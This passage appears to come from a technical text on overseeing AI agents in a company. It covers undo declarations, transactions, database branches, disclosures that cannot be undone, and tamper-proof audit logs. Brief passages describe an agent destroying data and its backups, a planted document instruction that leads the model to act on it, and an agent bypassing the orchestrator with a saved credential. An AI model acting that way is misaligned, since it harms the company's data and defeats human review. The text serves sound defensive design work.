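A mistaken approval does less harm if someone can reverse the action. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions by this property. Some, such as a search, leave the outside world unchanged and need no reversal. An action is reversible if a second action can restore everything to how it was before. It is irreversible if compensating for it is impossible or prohibitively costly.

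Compensation lies between these. It repairs the effect of an action without restoring the earlier state. A refund compensates for a payment, but both stay on the bank statement. Databases have used this idea since the 1980s in the saga pattern, which divides a long task into steps and gives each step a compensating action. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026) describes two agent systems built on this pattern, SagaLLM and STRATUS, and objects that people can examine the systems' recovery path only after the actions have run.

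*Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes stating the path beforehand, in a declaration for each function. In Dana's company, if the agent also had a function for deleting documents, the declarations might look like this:

```text
delete_document(id)       undo: restore_document(id)
                          who may undo: the owner or an administrator
                          cost: none
                          time limit: 30 days

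send_message(to, text)    undo: none
```

The orchestrator could then ask Dana only about calls that nobody can undo, which would save her attention for those. When one task uses several services, each can have a different time limit for undoing a call. *NaSh* (2025) suggests that every call return its own conditions for undoing it, and that a combined action take the earliest deadline. If the agent deletes a document and cancels a hotel booking, and the hotel holds the room for another 24 hours, Dana has 24 hours to reverse both.

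If an agent is to keep working after a rollback, its context needs to be restored along with the data. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together from a saved checkpoint, and keeps information from the failed attempt for the agent to use. If the orchestrator restored only an earlier context, that context would not show a message sent since then, and the agent might send it again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, lists such duplicates as a recovery failure, along with the reuse of permission that the agent has already used up. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any way to roll back.

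#### Copies, transactions and branches

Document stores can make deletion reversible by delaying it or by keeping old versions. This protects against an agent's mistakes only if the agent's credential doesn't allow it to empty the trash or remove the old versions. Backups need separate credentials for the same reason. In the PocketOS deletion, one call left the founder unable to access either the data or the backups.

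Databases offer transactions, which group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. Suppose Dana asks her agent to enter the new travel limits from the August memo. The agent can make the changes inside a transaction, check the totals, and cancel all the changes if the totals are wrong. Other users normally don't see the changes until the transaction commits. But open transactions can block other people's work, so the agent can't leave one open overnight for Dana to review.

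A branch suits a longer review. *BranchBench* (2026) defines it as a named, isolated state of the database that programs can change independently, and that shares unchanged data with the original. In the syntax of *Zeta-Lite* (2026), a small database that runs in a browser, the correction might look like this:

```sql
CREATE BRANCH new_limits;
UPDATE budgets SET travel_limit = 18000 WHERE team = 'Marketing';
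SELECT team, travel_limit FROM budgets;   -- Dana checks this
MERGE BRANCH new_limits;                  -- only if she approves
```

If Dana rejects the changes, the orchestrator drops the branch and the company's data stay unchanged. The branch also makes a program easier to approve, because Dana can look at what the program has done instead of predicting what it will do. An orchestrator could show her only the rows that differ, and run the merge itself so that the agent can't skip her review.

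*Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that on the database service Neon, agents created 20 times as many branches as people did and performed 50 times as many rollbacks. Current databases handle this much branching poorly. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) reports tests in which systems built for fast branching became 5 to 4,000 times slower at reading, depending on the number of branches and simultaneous users. Systems built for fast reading took 25 to 1,500 times longer to create a branch. These delays might cause trouble for an agent that tries hundreds of alternatives, though they would not for Dana's one branch a day.

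A branch contains only changes to the database, so if the agent's program calls `send_message` while working on one, dropping the branch won't unsend the message.

### One deletion and one disclosure

Suppose that at 10:00 the agent deletes the marketing team's budget sheet by mistake, and Dana notices at 10:05. She calls `restore_document`, which brings back the sheet with its old contents and access list. If a colleague ran a report at 10:03, it lacks marketing's budget and someone has to run it again. Apart from that, the only trace of the deletion is in the log. The restore works because the store kept a copy, Dana has the right to restore it, and she noticed within 30 days.

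Suppose that at 10:00 the agent sends the same sheet to a supplier. The company's copy is intact, so there is nothing to restore, and a backup, transaction or branch can't undo the disclosure. Dana can ask the supplier to delete the message, but he may already have read it, and she can't verify that no copy remains.

The company can improve its chances only by acting before the supplier reads the sheet. The orchestrator could hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, which would have let Dana cancel this one at 10:05. It could also send a link to the sheet instead of the sheet itself, and withdraw the link if the supplier hasn't opened it yet. After the supplier has read the sheet, the company can still make a leaked password or key worthless by replacing it, but that isn't possible for a budget or an employee's salary.

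Disclosure can't be reversed inside the company either. *Revisable by Design* classifies opening a document as an action that changes nothing outside the agent and needs no reversal. But if the document is a salary review and the agent's answer to Dana includes a figure from it, no reversal can make Dana forget it. An agent can therefore often delete data without a prior check, because the deletion can be undone if someone complains, but reading or sending restricted data needs a check beforehand.

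### What the log has to record

Someone who investigates the 10:00 message needs to know whether Dana sent it, approved it, or had no part in it. The store's log can't answer that if it contains only her name. The orchestrator should write a record for each call, such as this one from Dana's travel question:

```text
request      "Which teams overspent their travel budget in Q3?" (Dana, 09:58)
code         program 2 of this run, stored in full, with its hash
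caller       program
identity     subject: Dana; actor: finance agent
function     read_document
arguments    id = 8123
decision     allowed by policy; nobody asked
returned     document 8123, version 6
```

Comparing the request with the function and arguments shows how the agent's action differed from what Dana authorised. The identity shows whether Dana or the agent acted, provided the agent can't use her browser session or another saved credential. If it can, a read that appears in the store's log but not in the orchestrator's could have been made by Dana or by an agent that bypassed the orchestrator.

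The code and the returned data help identify the cause. If the program has no filter, the 1,000 reads were probably an error. If an earlier call returned a document with a planted instruction and the model then wrote a program that followed it, prompt injection is more likely. The model's later explanation is weak evidence, as in the PocketOS case.

For actions that need approval, the record should include exactly what the prompt displayed, who answered and when. A record that Dana approved a message means little if the prompt hid the recipient. People and agents also take turns on the same piece of work. For example, the agent might draft a message, Dana might change a sentence, and the agent might then send it. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) proposes recording events in enough detail to reconstruct who was responsible for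 what at each moment, but it does not test the method.

The agent must be unable to change these records. In the design by Parkinson and colleagues, the log of permissions and calls accepts only additions and belongs to the small set of components the company must trust. The log also needs protection from unauthorized reading. If it stored the full text of everything the functions returned, it would become a second copy of Dana's documents without their access lists. Recording each document's identifier and version instead avoids this, but the document store must then keep old versions for as long as the company keeps the log.

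A good log also makes repairs possible. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every outside effect, such as a message or payment, to the records that justified it. If Dana's company discovers in December that an expense note was forged, it can look up everything that relied on the note and correct it without checking all the agent's work from that autumn.
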